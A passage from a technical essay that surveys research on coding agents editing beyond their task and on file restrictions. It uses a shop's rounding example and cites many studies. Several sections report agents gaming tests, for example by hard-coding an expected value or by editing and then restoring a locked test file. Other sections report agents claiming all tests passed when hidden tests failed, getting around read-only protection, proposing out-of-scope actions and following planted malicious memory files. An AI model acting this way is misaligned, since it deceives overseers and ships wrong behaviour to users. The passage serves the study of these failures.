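Coding agents already make this kind of mistake. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous and Chowdhury, 2026) compared 7,191 pull requests (proposed sets of edits to a repository) by agents with 1,402 by people in Python projects. Agents introduced a breaking change in 3.45% of their pull requests, a lower rate than people did. The agents' rate was higher for routine maintenance, at 9.35%, and for refactoring, at 6.72%. Reviewers may be least alert to a break during refactoring, because refactoring means reorganising code without changing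 what it does.

### Which packages do coding agents choose?

Two studies drew on the same public collection of agents' pull requests but reported very different numbers of added packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests in four languages and found that only 1.3% added a package to a manifest, for a total of 2,128 additions. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests across seven ecosystems and found 53,277 dependency changes, of which 45%, or about 24,000, were additions.

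Wider coverage can hardly explain a gap of more than ten to one. Both teams used text patterns to find the changes in diffs, so they may have counted different things as new. Twist and Zhang's figure looks low for JavaScript and TypeScript, where they found additions in only 9 of 7,480 pull requests, and nobody has a reliable rate yet.

Singla and colleagues also checked the chosen versions against the security flaws that were public at the time. Agents picked a version with a known flaw in 2.46% of their additions and updates, compared with 1.64% for people, and in 87% of the agents' cases a fixed version was already available. The comparison is loose because the two groups may have been doing different work. People changed about ten dependencies per pull request and agents fewer than two, so people introduced more flawed versions per pull request. If Mir and colleagues' result also holds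 here, most of the flawed code would never run.

More recent agents still tend to choose old versions. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that called for a common package without naming it, and ran each task three times. Among the runs in which the agent declared the package, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 chose a version older than the latest release in 29%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Many of these outdated versions were for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated build steps, where both agents chose an outdated version every time. Without those runs, the figures are 10% and 22%.

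Whether the agent declared an old version depended mostly on how it added the package. Commands such as `uv add` and `cargo add` look up the latest release, and neither agent declared an old version in any Python or npm run. Old versions mostly appeared when the agent typed the version number from memory.

Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, checks the content of a manifest edit before the harness carries it out, which a path rule can't do. It looks up each package in the registry, blocks the edit if the manifest entry rules out the latest release or the package doesn't exist, and sends the agent a correction. It also checks package-manager commands. With YUL on, the agents ended with the latest version in 91 of the 96 runs where they had first declared an old one.

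The check for missing packages can catch names that language models invent. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 19.7% of the packages recommended by models didn't exist, and warns that attackers can register the invented names. Once an attacker registers a name, the check passes because the package now exists.

YUL also pushes projects towards new releases, which is good for security but can change how the projects behave. Both agents sometimes deliberately chose an older version for compatibility. YUL would accept the shop's new line, `pdfinvoice>=2.0`, because it allows the latest release. It checks only the packages named in the manifest, so it wouldn't report the four others that come with `pdfinvoice` or the older `textkit` that the refund page uses.

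## Which files change behaviour without holding the program's main code?

A manifest contains none of the shop's own code, yet one new line in it could change the refund page. Most repositories hold many other such files. What an edit to one of them can do depends on which program reads the file, when, and what that program does with the contents. The path only hints at this, because a file called `settings.toml` may set a colour in one project and the rules for who gets a refund in another.

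| Kind of file | Who reads it | When | What an edit can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime settings and feature flags | The program itself | At start-up or while it runs | All code that uses the value |
| Database migration | A migration tool | Usually once, when a new version goes live | Stored data, and so every program that uses it |
| Stylesheet | The customer's browser | When a page loads | The look of every page that uses it |
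| Build or install script | A build tool or package manager | When someone builds or installs the program | What goes into the program and how it starts |
| Continuous-integration workflow | A service that tests and releases code | Often after each submitted change | Which checks run and what the service releases |
| Test configuration | The test runner | During a test run | The conditions under which tests run |
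| Agent instruction file | A coding agent | At the start of a session | Later edits to any file the agent may change |

### From settings to workflows

*Runtime settings* are values that a program looks up rather than values fixed in its code. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes a shop whose settings file contains the minimum order total for free shipping. If someone lowers it from 100 to 50, an order of 60 ships free, although the code hasn't changed. In the paper's demonstration, a coding agent that had read the file before the change still answered afterwards that the order didn't qualify.

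A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off, so a team can install new code before customers use it. A one-word change to a flag may activate thousands of lines that somebody else wrote months ago and that don't appear in the diff. Tests may also miss a problem, because many projects run them with separate settings.

A *database migration* is a script that changes the structure or contents of a database. Suppose the shop stores amounts with three decimals in PostgreSQL, a common database system, and the agent writes a migration that reduces them to two. PostgreSQL rounds ties away from zero, so a stored refund of 2.125 becomes 2.13. `round_money` would have made it 2.12, but it now receives an amount that is already rounded. Every program that reads the table gets the new amount, including programs in other repositories. Restoring the migration's old text in Git doesn't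 recover the third decimal.

*Stylesheets* tell a browser how to display a page. Suppose the agent hides the "Print" button on the invoice page with a rule that hides everything labelled `secondary`. If the refund page uses the same stylesheet and its "Request a refund" button has the same label, customers can no longer see that button. `test_refund` still passes because the server would still handle a refund request correctly.

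*Build scripts* turn source files into a runnable program, and they often set the command that starts it. An agent trying to make the shop faster might add Python's `-O` option to that command. The option removes `assert` statements, which stop a program if a condition is false. If `refund.py` relies on an `assert` to reject refunds larger than the original payment, the shop will start paying those refunds.

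*Continuous integration* means building and testing a program automatically whenever someone submits a change. GitHub Actions, for example, runs the steps listed in workflow files in `.github/workflows`. If an agent removes the step that runs the refund tests, the program behaves exactly as before and Δ is empty, but a later edit can break refunds without anyone noticing. Workflows often publish new versions too, so an edit to one can determine which version customers get.

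### A test file that works by location

The same test configuration text can have different effects in different folders. Python's widely used test runner, pytest, looks for files named `conftest.py`, which can contain functions called fixtures that prepare what a test needs. A `conftest.py` provides fixtures for an entire directory, according to pytest's documentation. Pytest's *How to use fixtures* explains that a fixture marked `autouse` affects even tests that never request it.

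Suppose the shop keeps its invoice tests in `tests/invoices` and its refund tests in `tests/refunds`, and `round_money` again takes its mode from the decimal context. The developer changes `test_invoice` to expect 2.13 for an invoice of 2.125 and asks the agent to make it pass. Instead of changing the program, the agent creates `tests/invoices/conftest.py`:

```python
import pytest
from decimal import ROUND_HALF_UP, localcontext

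@pytest.fixture(autouse=True)
def half_up():
    with localcontext(rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP):
        yield
```

The fixture turns on half-up rounding before each invoice test and restores the old mode afterwards. `test_invoice` now passes, but customers still get invoices for 2.12, because the shop's program never loads `conftest.py`. If the agent moves the file up one folder, to `tests/conftest.py`, the fixture also applies to the refund tests. A test that expects 2.12 for a refund of 2.125 will then fail.

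A path rule meant to stop agents from tampering with tests leaves `conftest.py` writable if it protects only files whose names begin with `test_`. Protecting the whole `tests` folder is better but may not be enough, because pytest also loads `conftest.py` files from parent folders. According to pytest's *Writing plugins*, pytest by default searches up to the folder that contains its configuration file, which is often the top of the repository.

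### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Some influential files have no human author. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025 because of a file its own systems had generated. A coding agent did not cause the outage. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Global Outage Traced to Internal Database Change* (2025) describes engineers rolling out a change to database permissions meant to improve security.

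Cloudflare's own report (2025) describes what followed. One of its services scores each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot. The machine-learning model that calculates the score needs a "feature file", which lists the traits of a request that the model should use. Every five minutes, a database query generated a new feature file, and Cloudflare sent it to all the machines in its network.

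The query selected the columns of a table without naming its database. That had been harmless because the query had access to only one database. At 11:05 UTC, the engineers gave database users explicit access to a second one, which held the underlying tables. The query then returned columns from both, so the feature file contained duplicates.

To save time, the software that routes traffic reserved memory for a maximum of 200 features. It normally used about 60. The new file contained more than 200, and the software had no way to recover from that error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. (Cloudflare puts the file at double its usual size, which can't be the whole explanation, since twice 60 is only 120.)

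The same file affected customers still using an older version of the routing software differently. They saw no errors, but every request got a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would therefore have turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use it noticed nothing.

The cause was hard to find because the engineers were updating the database cluster gradually. Whether a new feature file was good or bad depended on which part of the cluster ran the query, so the network kept failing and recovering. The team at first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time. At 14:24 the team stopped producing new feature files and prepared to distribute an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally by 17:06.

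The routing software broke without anyone editing it. An agent allowed to edit only the script that sets database permissions could have made the same change without violating its file-level permission. A call graph of the routing software wouldn't have shown the connection, because it ran through a database query and a generated file.

Cloudflare's first planned remedy was to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks user input. The routing software could, for instance, reject a file with too many features and keep using the last good one. A check made when the software reads the file works no matter who or what changed the file.

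### Protected paths inside a writable folder

Makers of coding agents know that some project files need more protection than others. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's default sandbox makes the working folder writable but keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only, along with everything in them. If `.git` is a pointer to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too.

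Claude Code has a much longer list. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the list prevents accidental damage to the state of the repository and to Claude's own configuration. An ordinary allow rule can't approve a write to these paths in advance. What happens instead depends on the mode the user has chosen:

| Claude Code mode | Response to a write to a protected path |
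|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of edits | Asks the user |
| Auto | Has a second model review the write |
| Only pre-approved tools | Refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Allows it |

Version-control data needs protection because developers need it to undo a bad edit, as do the harness's own settings because they determine what the agent may do in later sessions. More generally, a program outside a sandbox may later act on a file written inside it.

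The other entries on Claude Code's list include editor settings, shell start-up files, and the settings of package managers and build tools. Some other program reads each of these files automatically. Anthropic has in effect sorted files by role and then listed them by path. By November 2026, it had added some entries that depend on role alone. Claude Code now protects any settings file that the user specified when starting the session, whatever its name or location.

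Most of the list is still fixed names, though, and it leaves out `.github/workflows`, `conftest.py` and `package.json`. An agent could therefore remove the refund tests from a workflow without triggering this protection. A vendor's list also cannot include files whose special role is specific to one project, such as the shop's `settings.toml` or Cloudflare's feature file. A fixed list can be too strict as well, since changing the font size in an editor's settings gets the same treatment as changing the commands the editor runs.

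Developers can add their own protected paths. One OpenAI example makes `.devcontainer`, a folder that describes a project's development environment, read-only inside a writable project. To find more paths to protect, a developer could record which files a test run opens, as Ekstazi does. That would reveal `settings.toml` and `conftest.py`, but not the workflow or the stylesheet, which other machines read. Protection doesn't help when the task is to write a migration or change a workflow, because the agent needs write access. Someone then has to work out what the edit does.

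### Files that steer later agents

Files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` tell coding agents how to build a project, where its parts are and which conventions to follow. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a count in which 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents. Editing such a file doesn't change the program, so a scope check that compares *P* with *P′* will find no difference. But the new instructions can influence every later task that any developer gives an agent on the project.

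The instructions can also become wrong without anyone editing them. Suppose the shop's `CLAUDE.md` contains the line "Round all amounts half-even", and an agent that may edit only `invoice.py` correctly switches invoices to half-up. The agent isn't allowed to update the line, so the next agent to work on invoices may follow it and undo the change.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested how agents handle such conflicts. They built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently followed one convention and the instruction file prescribed another, such as `print` instead of `logging` for messages. Claude Code and Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, then added a feature to each project. Each agent did this twice with the original set-up and twice with an extra instruction, for 320 runs in all.

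Without the extra instruction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Codex CLI had unrestricted write access in this experiment. Limiting it to a few writable files would have prevented most of the rewriting, but the new code could still have followed the wrong convention.

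The extra instruction, a single sentence in the user's own instruction file, was for the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report the disagreement. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, the rewrites stopped, and the tests passed in every run.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the harness presents the two sources. The instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models are trained to give less weight. Their result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a direct order to prefer the code might work for other reasons. In all 40 projects, the instruction file was the outdated source. If a team has just written down a new convention but hasn't yet converted its code, the same order would be an instruction to keep using the old convention.

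An outdated path or command does less lasting harm, because the agent usually gets an error and looks elsewhere. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from real repositories and had two models fix bugs with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. The agents fixed the bug in nearly all of the 732 runs.

One of the instructions was a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but agents often passed its output through a second command that shortened it, so the shell reported success. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing. The model needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command. No agent repaired any of the instruction files.

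Even up-to-date instructions can make a coding agent perform worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents the same 278-word rules file. Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required a safeguard against repeated requests, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI added the safeguard, and the other agents kept to the task. Dhuri ran each combination only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

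### Can a memory file make code less secure?

Someone might also plant bad instructions on purpose. In October 2026, *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller) tested whether doing this in "memory files", the paper's term for files such as `CLAUDE.md`, leads agents to write vulnerable code. For each of 12 types of weakness, the researchers wrote a mild and a forceful version of a file that presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering. Claude Code and two set-ups of another agent, OpenCode, then filled in missing code in 36 tasks from real C and C++ projects. The researchers checked whether an input known to expose the weakness still caused a failure.

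The results were inconsistent. With a memory file, the share of secure solutions ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than without one, and it was higher in four of the six comparisons. In 30 of 204 pairs of solutions, only one solution was secure. It came from the run without the file in 15 pairs and from the run with it in the other 15, as expected by chance.

Each agent did each task only once per version, and the researchers say they can't distinguish a change of fewer than six tasks from chance, so this result doesn't show that malicious memory files are harmless. It doesn't contradict Xu and Wu's result either. Following an instruction to use `print` always shows in the code, but leaving out a check creates a vulnerability only where the code needed it.

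A developer can't rely on the agent to report the problem. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages, whereas OpenCode rarely did so outside its reasoning, which developers may not read. OpenCode's reasoning described the file as an attack in 18 sessions, but only four of those sessions' final messages mentioned the file. Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code. Compared with the run without the file, three of the 18 sessions lost security and two gained it.

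Neither Codex's three protected folders nor Claude Code's list covers an instruction file at the top of a repository, so a developer who wants to protect one has to add a rule. Agents can't correct outdated lines in a read-only file, but they never corrected them in Mehtiyev and colleagues' runs anyway. With Xu and Wu's extra sentence, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs, so the developer can correct the file by hand.

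## What happens when coding agents work under file restrictions?

A developer who makes `CLAUDE.md` read-only can expect its text to remain unchanged during the agent's next task, but the agent will still complete the task in whatever files remain open to it. Several teams have tested agents under similar restrictions, mostly in 2026. The restrictions largely kept agents out of the files they covered, but had much less influence on what agents did in other files.

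### Unwanted edits inside the right file

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents about 7,400 tasks built from 115 real Python repositories. In some, the agent has to write a missing function. In others, it has to move or delete code, or run or test a function without changing it. Eleven measures cover problems such as creating an unrequested file, changing code next to the target, installing a package or failing to do the task. Each combination of agent and model attempted 1,000 of the tasks. All the models date from 2025, so they are well behind the current ones.

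In the 600 tasks that asked for a missing function, the agents rarely edited another existing file. They changed things they should have left alone in the target file much more often. The table gives the share of tasks for eight of the ten combinations. (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno are open-source agents that can run different models.)

| Agent and model | Edited another existing file | Changed code around the function | Changed the function's signature | Changed the docstring |
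|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 6.3% | 3.3% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 26.7% |
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 50.5% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 8.0% | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| smolagents, Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.0% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 22.0% |
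| Agno, GPT-5 | 0.2% | 15.5% | 0.2% | 31.0% |

For the last three columns, a program parses the agent's file and compares its structure with the original. The docstring column, which Do and colleagues call "Body Change", has the highest rates. Despite the name, the measure compares only the docstring, the text that documents the function, because each agent in these tasks has to write its own code for the missing function. Python doesn't use the docstring to run the function, so changing it doesn't alter behaviour unless the program reads its own docstrings, as some command-line tools do to build their help pages.

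OpenHands with GPT-5 has the highest docstring rate in the table and one of the lowest rates for changing the surrounding code. The surrounding code matters more for the shop, because a changed constant or import in `money.py` can affect every file that uses it. The column for surrounding code records any difference from the original, including some that won't change what the program does.

In the tasks about moving and deleting code, Claude Code's "Body Change" rate was 30%. This measure compares the whole function, so it also counts cases where an agent tidies up a function while moving it, even if the function still does the same thing.

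None of the 11 measures involves running the finished function. A language model labels whether the agent did the task, using the agent's log, and those labels matched human annotators' labels only 72% of the time.

### What Progent's file policies left open

*Progent* (2025) checks an agent's tool calls against a policy that is meant to allow only the actions the task needs. A policy can permit or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments, such as a file's path. People usually have to write these policies by hand, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that they make mistakes when they do.

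Do and colleagues wrote a Progent policy for each kind of task. An agent asked to write a function could modify only the target file, and could not create or delete any. An agent asked to run or test a function could not modify or delete anything. They then compared these policies with four other set-ups, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Set-up | Changed function text, smolagents | Changed function text, OpenHands | Failed the task, smolagents | Failed the task, OpenHands |
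|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.9% | 16.9% | 32.1% | 40.1% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 11.7% | 18.6% | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| Progent file policies | 8.7% | 13.4% | 29.0% | 30.1% |
| Five special tools | 4.7% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| CODE-KIT | 0.3% | 10.7% | 23.9% | 24.8% |

"Function text" again means the docstring in the writing tasks and the whole function in the other tasks. Each figure is an average across the three kinds of task.

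The policies don't limit edits within an authorised file, so most of the unwanted changes to functions remained. The rate of these changes fell by about three percentage points for each agent, which is more than a path rule can easily explain. For OpenHands, about one point of the drop could come from tasks that involved running and testing functions, where the policy banned all modifications. The rest may be variation between runs.

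The policies did not appear to reduce the work completed, since both agents failed fewer tasks with them than without. Do and colleagues caution against comparing Progent directly with the other set-ups, because it blocks actions outright. They also leave out its rates for unrequested file creation, updates and deletion, which makes its overall average misleading. With smolagents, Progent averaged 14.9% across the remaining measures, slightly better than the average of about 15.6% on the same measures with no restriction. The overall unrestricted average is lower, at 12.8%, because it includes the three rates missing for Progent, which are low. With OpenHands, the average on the same measures fell from about 21.4% with no restriction to 17.1% with Progent.

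Restricting the editing tool itself had a larger effect. One of Do and colleagues' five special tools replaces only the body of a named function. Agents sometimes picked the wrong tool when all five were available, so CODE-KIT has a second model choose a few tools and guidelines for each task. This nearly eliminated unwanted changes to functions in smolagents. It helped OpenHands less, perhaps because that agent kept its ordinary file editor and shell and could bypass the special tools.

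A tool that can edit only `round_money` would stop an agent from changing other functions in `money.py`. The agent could still switch the rounding mode, which would change refunds as before, because the tool restricts only which text the agent can edit.

### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

Agents can also change far more than necessary within a single function. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions, put one or two small bugs in each, and asked models to fix them. They knew the smallest fix for each function because it reversed the change they had made. In one example, changing one line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and data type conversions.

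The team measured excess editing as the share of a function's tokens (words and symbols of code) that a model changed, minus the share that the smallest fix would have changed. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195. Asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible cut this to 0.131 and raised the share of fixes that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than those in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*. Opus 4.7 made small edits even without the request.

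Differences in the requests and models may explain why this result seems to conflict with the comparison above, where written rules barely helped. Zhu and colleagues asked for one specific thing, while the earlier rules covered general good practice, such as inspecting the relevant files first.

Excess editing measures changes to text, so a high score doesn't prove that behaviour changed. Reviewers looked at 100 of the largest edits that passed the tests. Of the edits they could classify, they judged 82% to contain unnecessary changes and the rest to be valid alternative fixes. The unnecessary changes included new checks and different outputs, which can easily affect other code. For example, if `round_money` starts rejecting negative amounts, refunds may stop working even though every test of the original bug still passes.

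### Telling the agent what each file is for

A path rule says only whether an agent may write to a file. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tried giving the agent more information about each file's role in the task. Their "Boundary Contracts" use four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example for changing how invoices round |
|---|---|---|
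| Editable | The agent may change it | `invoice.py` |
| Inspect-only | The agent should read it but leave it alone | `money.py` |
| Required | The task needs it | `test_invoice.py` |
| Protected | The agent should not change it | `refund.py` |

The "required" label adds something that a permission lacks. A request to change invoices may not mention tests, but the new behaviour needs one.

The team tested the idea on 40 routine maintenance tasks, such as adding a field to a response or changing a calculation, in one company's repository of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. A separate agent wrote each contract from prepared notes on how the company usually makes such changes, without seeing the expected solution. A Codex-based agent then did every task twice, once with the contract and once without. The paper doesn't name the model, so it's unclear how old the model is.

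The team also looked separately at the 21 tasks in which both runs edited at least one file in common:

| | All 40, without contract | All 40, with contract | 21 tasks, without contract | 21 tasks, with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra edits, beyond those expected | 56 | 22 | 29 | 9 |
| Required behaviour covered | 43% | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 | 19 | 11 |
| Strictly acceptable patches | 9 | 18 | 7 | 11 |

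A patch was strictly acceptable if it had all the required behaviour and test evidence and the review found no blocking defect or regression risk. The agent also missed fewer of the edits it should have made (34 instead of 62).

The contract might have worked only by telling the agent where to look. The 21-task comparison is an attempt to account for this, since it covers tasks where both runs had found at least one of the same files. Extra edits still fell by more than two-thirds, which suggests that the labels also discouraged unnecessary changes. But even in these tasks, the agent may have needed the contract to find other useful files. Five of the nine additional acceptable patches also came from the other 19 tasks, where the more natural explanation is that the contract helped the agent find the right files.

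Eun and colleagues describe the study as a pilot, and its results are tentative. The agent ran each task only once per condition, so chance may account for some of the difference. The team didn't run the full test suite. A language model drafted an assessment of each patch, and one person checked and corrected it. A patch judged acceptable could therefore still break something when the program ran.

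The labels were also only advisory. The harness would not have stopped the agent from editing a protected file, so the pilot can't show what happens when a contract is enforced as a permission.

### When the boundary is too narrow

Even with a contract, 22 of the 40 patches were not strictly acceptable. In some cases, the contract was too narrow or left out a file the task needed. In others, the agent found the right place but wrote the wrong code. Eun and colleagues don't give separate counts, so it isn't clear how often the contract caused the failure.

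Unlike advice, an enforced file permission still constrains an agent when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose an agent may edit only `money.py` and must change how invoices are rounded. As shown earlier, the clean solution also requires an edit to `invoice.py`. The agent can stop and ask for access, or it can make the whole change in `money.py`. The second option also changes refunds, even though the agent edits only the file it was allowed to edit.

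Eun and colleagues suggest three ways to handle a change that requires edits outside the permitted files. The harness could forbid the edits, a person or another agent could approve an extension of the boundary, or the agent could extend the boundary itself and record why. Letting agents extend their own boundary gives up most of the protection. Requiring approval keeps it but interrupts the approver, and the developer learns from the request that the change reaches further than expected.

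The team also proposes an experiment to help settle how strict file restrictions should be. Researchers could take contracts that work, remove a required file or unprotect a sensitive one, and see how the agent's patches change. Small mistakes in the boundary might make little difference, or one missing file might make the patch fail.

### Read-only tests and the code they check

A developer can lock the tests so that an agent can't change them to fit its code. To see how agents respond, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the tasks' descriptions, so that no correct solution could pass. The agents had instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had broken them.

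The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. They often passed the tests anyway. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks from real repositories where one expected value in the tests was wrong. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that passed them without doing what the description asked.

The researchers then made the tests effectively read-only by restoring the originals before scoring. The agents did as well on ordinary tasks as before, and editing the tests no longer gained them anything. This worked best for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied mainly on such edits, but it didn't stop models from changing the program to fit a wrong test. Hiding the tests entirely brought illegitimate passes close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

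The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose `test_refund.py` is read-only and wrongly expects 2.13 for a refund of 2.125. An agent that is allowed to edit `refund.py` can add a line that returns 2.13 for exactly that amount. The test then passes and the locked file is unchanged, but customers whose refund comes to 2.125 get the wrong amount.

Newer models mostly take this approach. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the description. Seven recent models each did every task six times, under different kinds of pressure. The instructions forbade changes to the test file, but nothing enforced this.

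| Model | Illegitimate passes, out of 120 | Edited the test file | Changed the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 69 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 65 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Of the 467 illegitimate passes, 440 came from changes to the solution file, which the agents had to be able to edit. Locking the test file could have prevented at most 27, or 6%, and some of those agents might have changed the solution instead. The proportion could differ in large repositories, where passing a wrong test may take more than a line or two.

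Claude's two zeros don't hold in every study. In Ghosh (2026), *Truthgate*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, always by fitting the solution to the incorrect test. In three runs, Sonnet also edited the test file, ran the tests, and then restored the original text. Comparing the file before and after each of these runs would have shown no change, but locking it during the run would have blocked the edit.

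A restriction can also block one way of cheating but leave another open. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks and let them edit the script that calculated their score. The agents, built on two small, now dated open models, tried to change the script in about half of their runs. When the researchers used a clean copy of the script, those edits no longer affected the score. But a scripted attacker could still cheat by reading the test data during training, until the researchers blocked that too.

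### Written rules and enforced ones

In several of these studies, a clear instruction did more than restricting access to a file could have done. Ozer and Nti instructed agents to follow the description if a test contradicted it, and the illegitimate passes disappeared in all 280 runs across seven models. In *ImpossibleBench*, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate of such passes on one set of tasks from 92% to 1%. These instructions specify what the agent should do, so they also apply inside the files it may edit.

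Agents often exceed their authority because nobody has told them its limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) studied Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code with recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5. The tasks included restarting services and deleting old branches, rather than editing code. The agents proposed 143 actions that the benchmark did not allow. In 132 cases, the rule they broke appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool outputs.

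In each product, a second model checked proposed actions. These checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions. The researchers then added a sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

That instruction worked for things with an owner and a name. A developer can also write "change invoices but leave refunds alone", and the agent may well try to comply, but it's harder for a checker to tell whether the agent has done so. The checker can look up who owns a branch, but it can't tell from the line `rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP` that refunds use it.

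*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found that recent models sometimes got around the protection on a read-only file they needed to edit. A written ban stopped GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro from doing this, but not Kimi K3.

Dhuri's comparison of four agents with one rules file, described earlier, also compared written rules with an enforced limit. Three of the agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode) were put in situations that could lead them to do something forbidden, such as using a web address marked as off limits. A gate, a simple filter with no model in it, blocked and logged forbidden requests. The agents attempted such requests in only 5 of 90 gated runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every forbidden request.

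So few attempts can't show whether the rules file made a difference. An error in the run script also meant that the gate was in place for every web-request test with the rules file or with no file, so it is unknown how many requests would have got through with only the rules file to stop them. In a third group of runs, with an unrelated file and no gate, such requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs. The study also didn't test limits on which files an agent could edit.

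Codex CLI's drop in score is more relevant to the shop. The agent added a safeguard against repeated requests that made the program reject any request without a special key, including ones that should have worked. In 11 of 36 steps, the agent reported that it had finished and that all tests passed, but fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests passed. The agent's own tests had passed because they were written to fit the new requirement. All of these edits could have been in files the agent was allowed to change.

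### How would these studies score the rounding edit?

The shop's original problem, in which switching `round_money` to half-up rounding also changed refunds, is a useful test of what each study can detect.

| Study | What it would check | Result for this edit |
|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues | Other files, surrounding code, signature, function text | At most a changed function, with nothing about refunds |
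| Zhu and colleagues | Size of the edit compared with the smallest fix | No excess if the smallest fix is the same word |
| Eun and colleagues | Expected files, required behaviour, review of the patch | A problem only if the review notices refunds |
| Ozer and Nti | Changes to the test file, passing a contradictory test | No problem |
| Dhuri | Hidden tests of the task | A problem only if a test refunds an affected amount |

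Dhuri's hidden tests and the tests in the earlier experiment, in which agents received a map of likely impact, come closest to measuring the semantic effect because they run the program. But they can reveal only the changes that somebody thought to test for.

None of these teams measured everything that an edit changed. To do so, they would have to give agents the same tasks with and without a file restriction, then compare each program's behaviour outside the task before and after the edits, for instance by running both versions on the same inputs. Until someone does this, it is unknown whether restricted agents cause fewer side effects or just cause them by editing fewer files.

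## Can a check prove that an edit leaves other behaviour unchanged?

A proof can cover every input, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody chose, which is why `test_refund` missed the rounding edit. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that can tell for every edit whether other behaviour stays the same, but a scope check can accept the edits it proves harmless and pass the rest to a person.

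In *Using program slicing in software maintenance*, Gallagher and Lyle (1991) worked out such a check for maintainers of old programs. The check divides a program by variable instead of by file, and lets the maintainer change only the parts that no other variable's computation uses.

### Editing inside a slice

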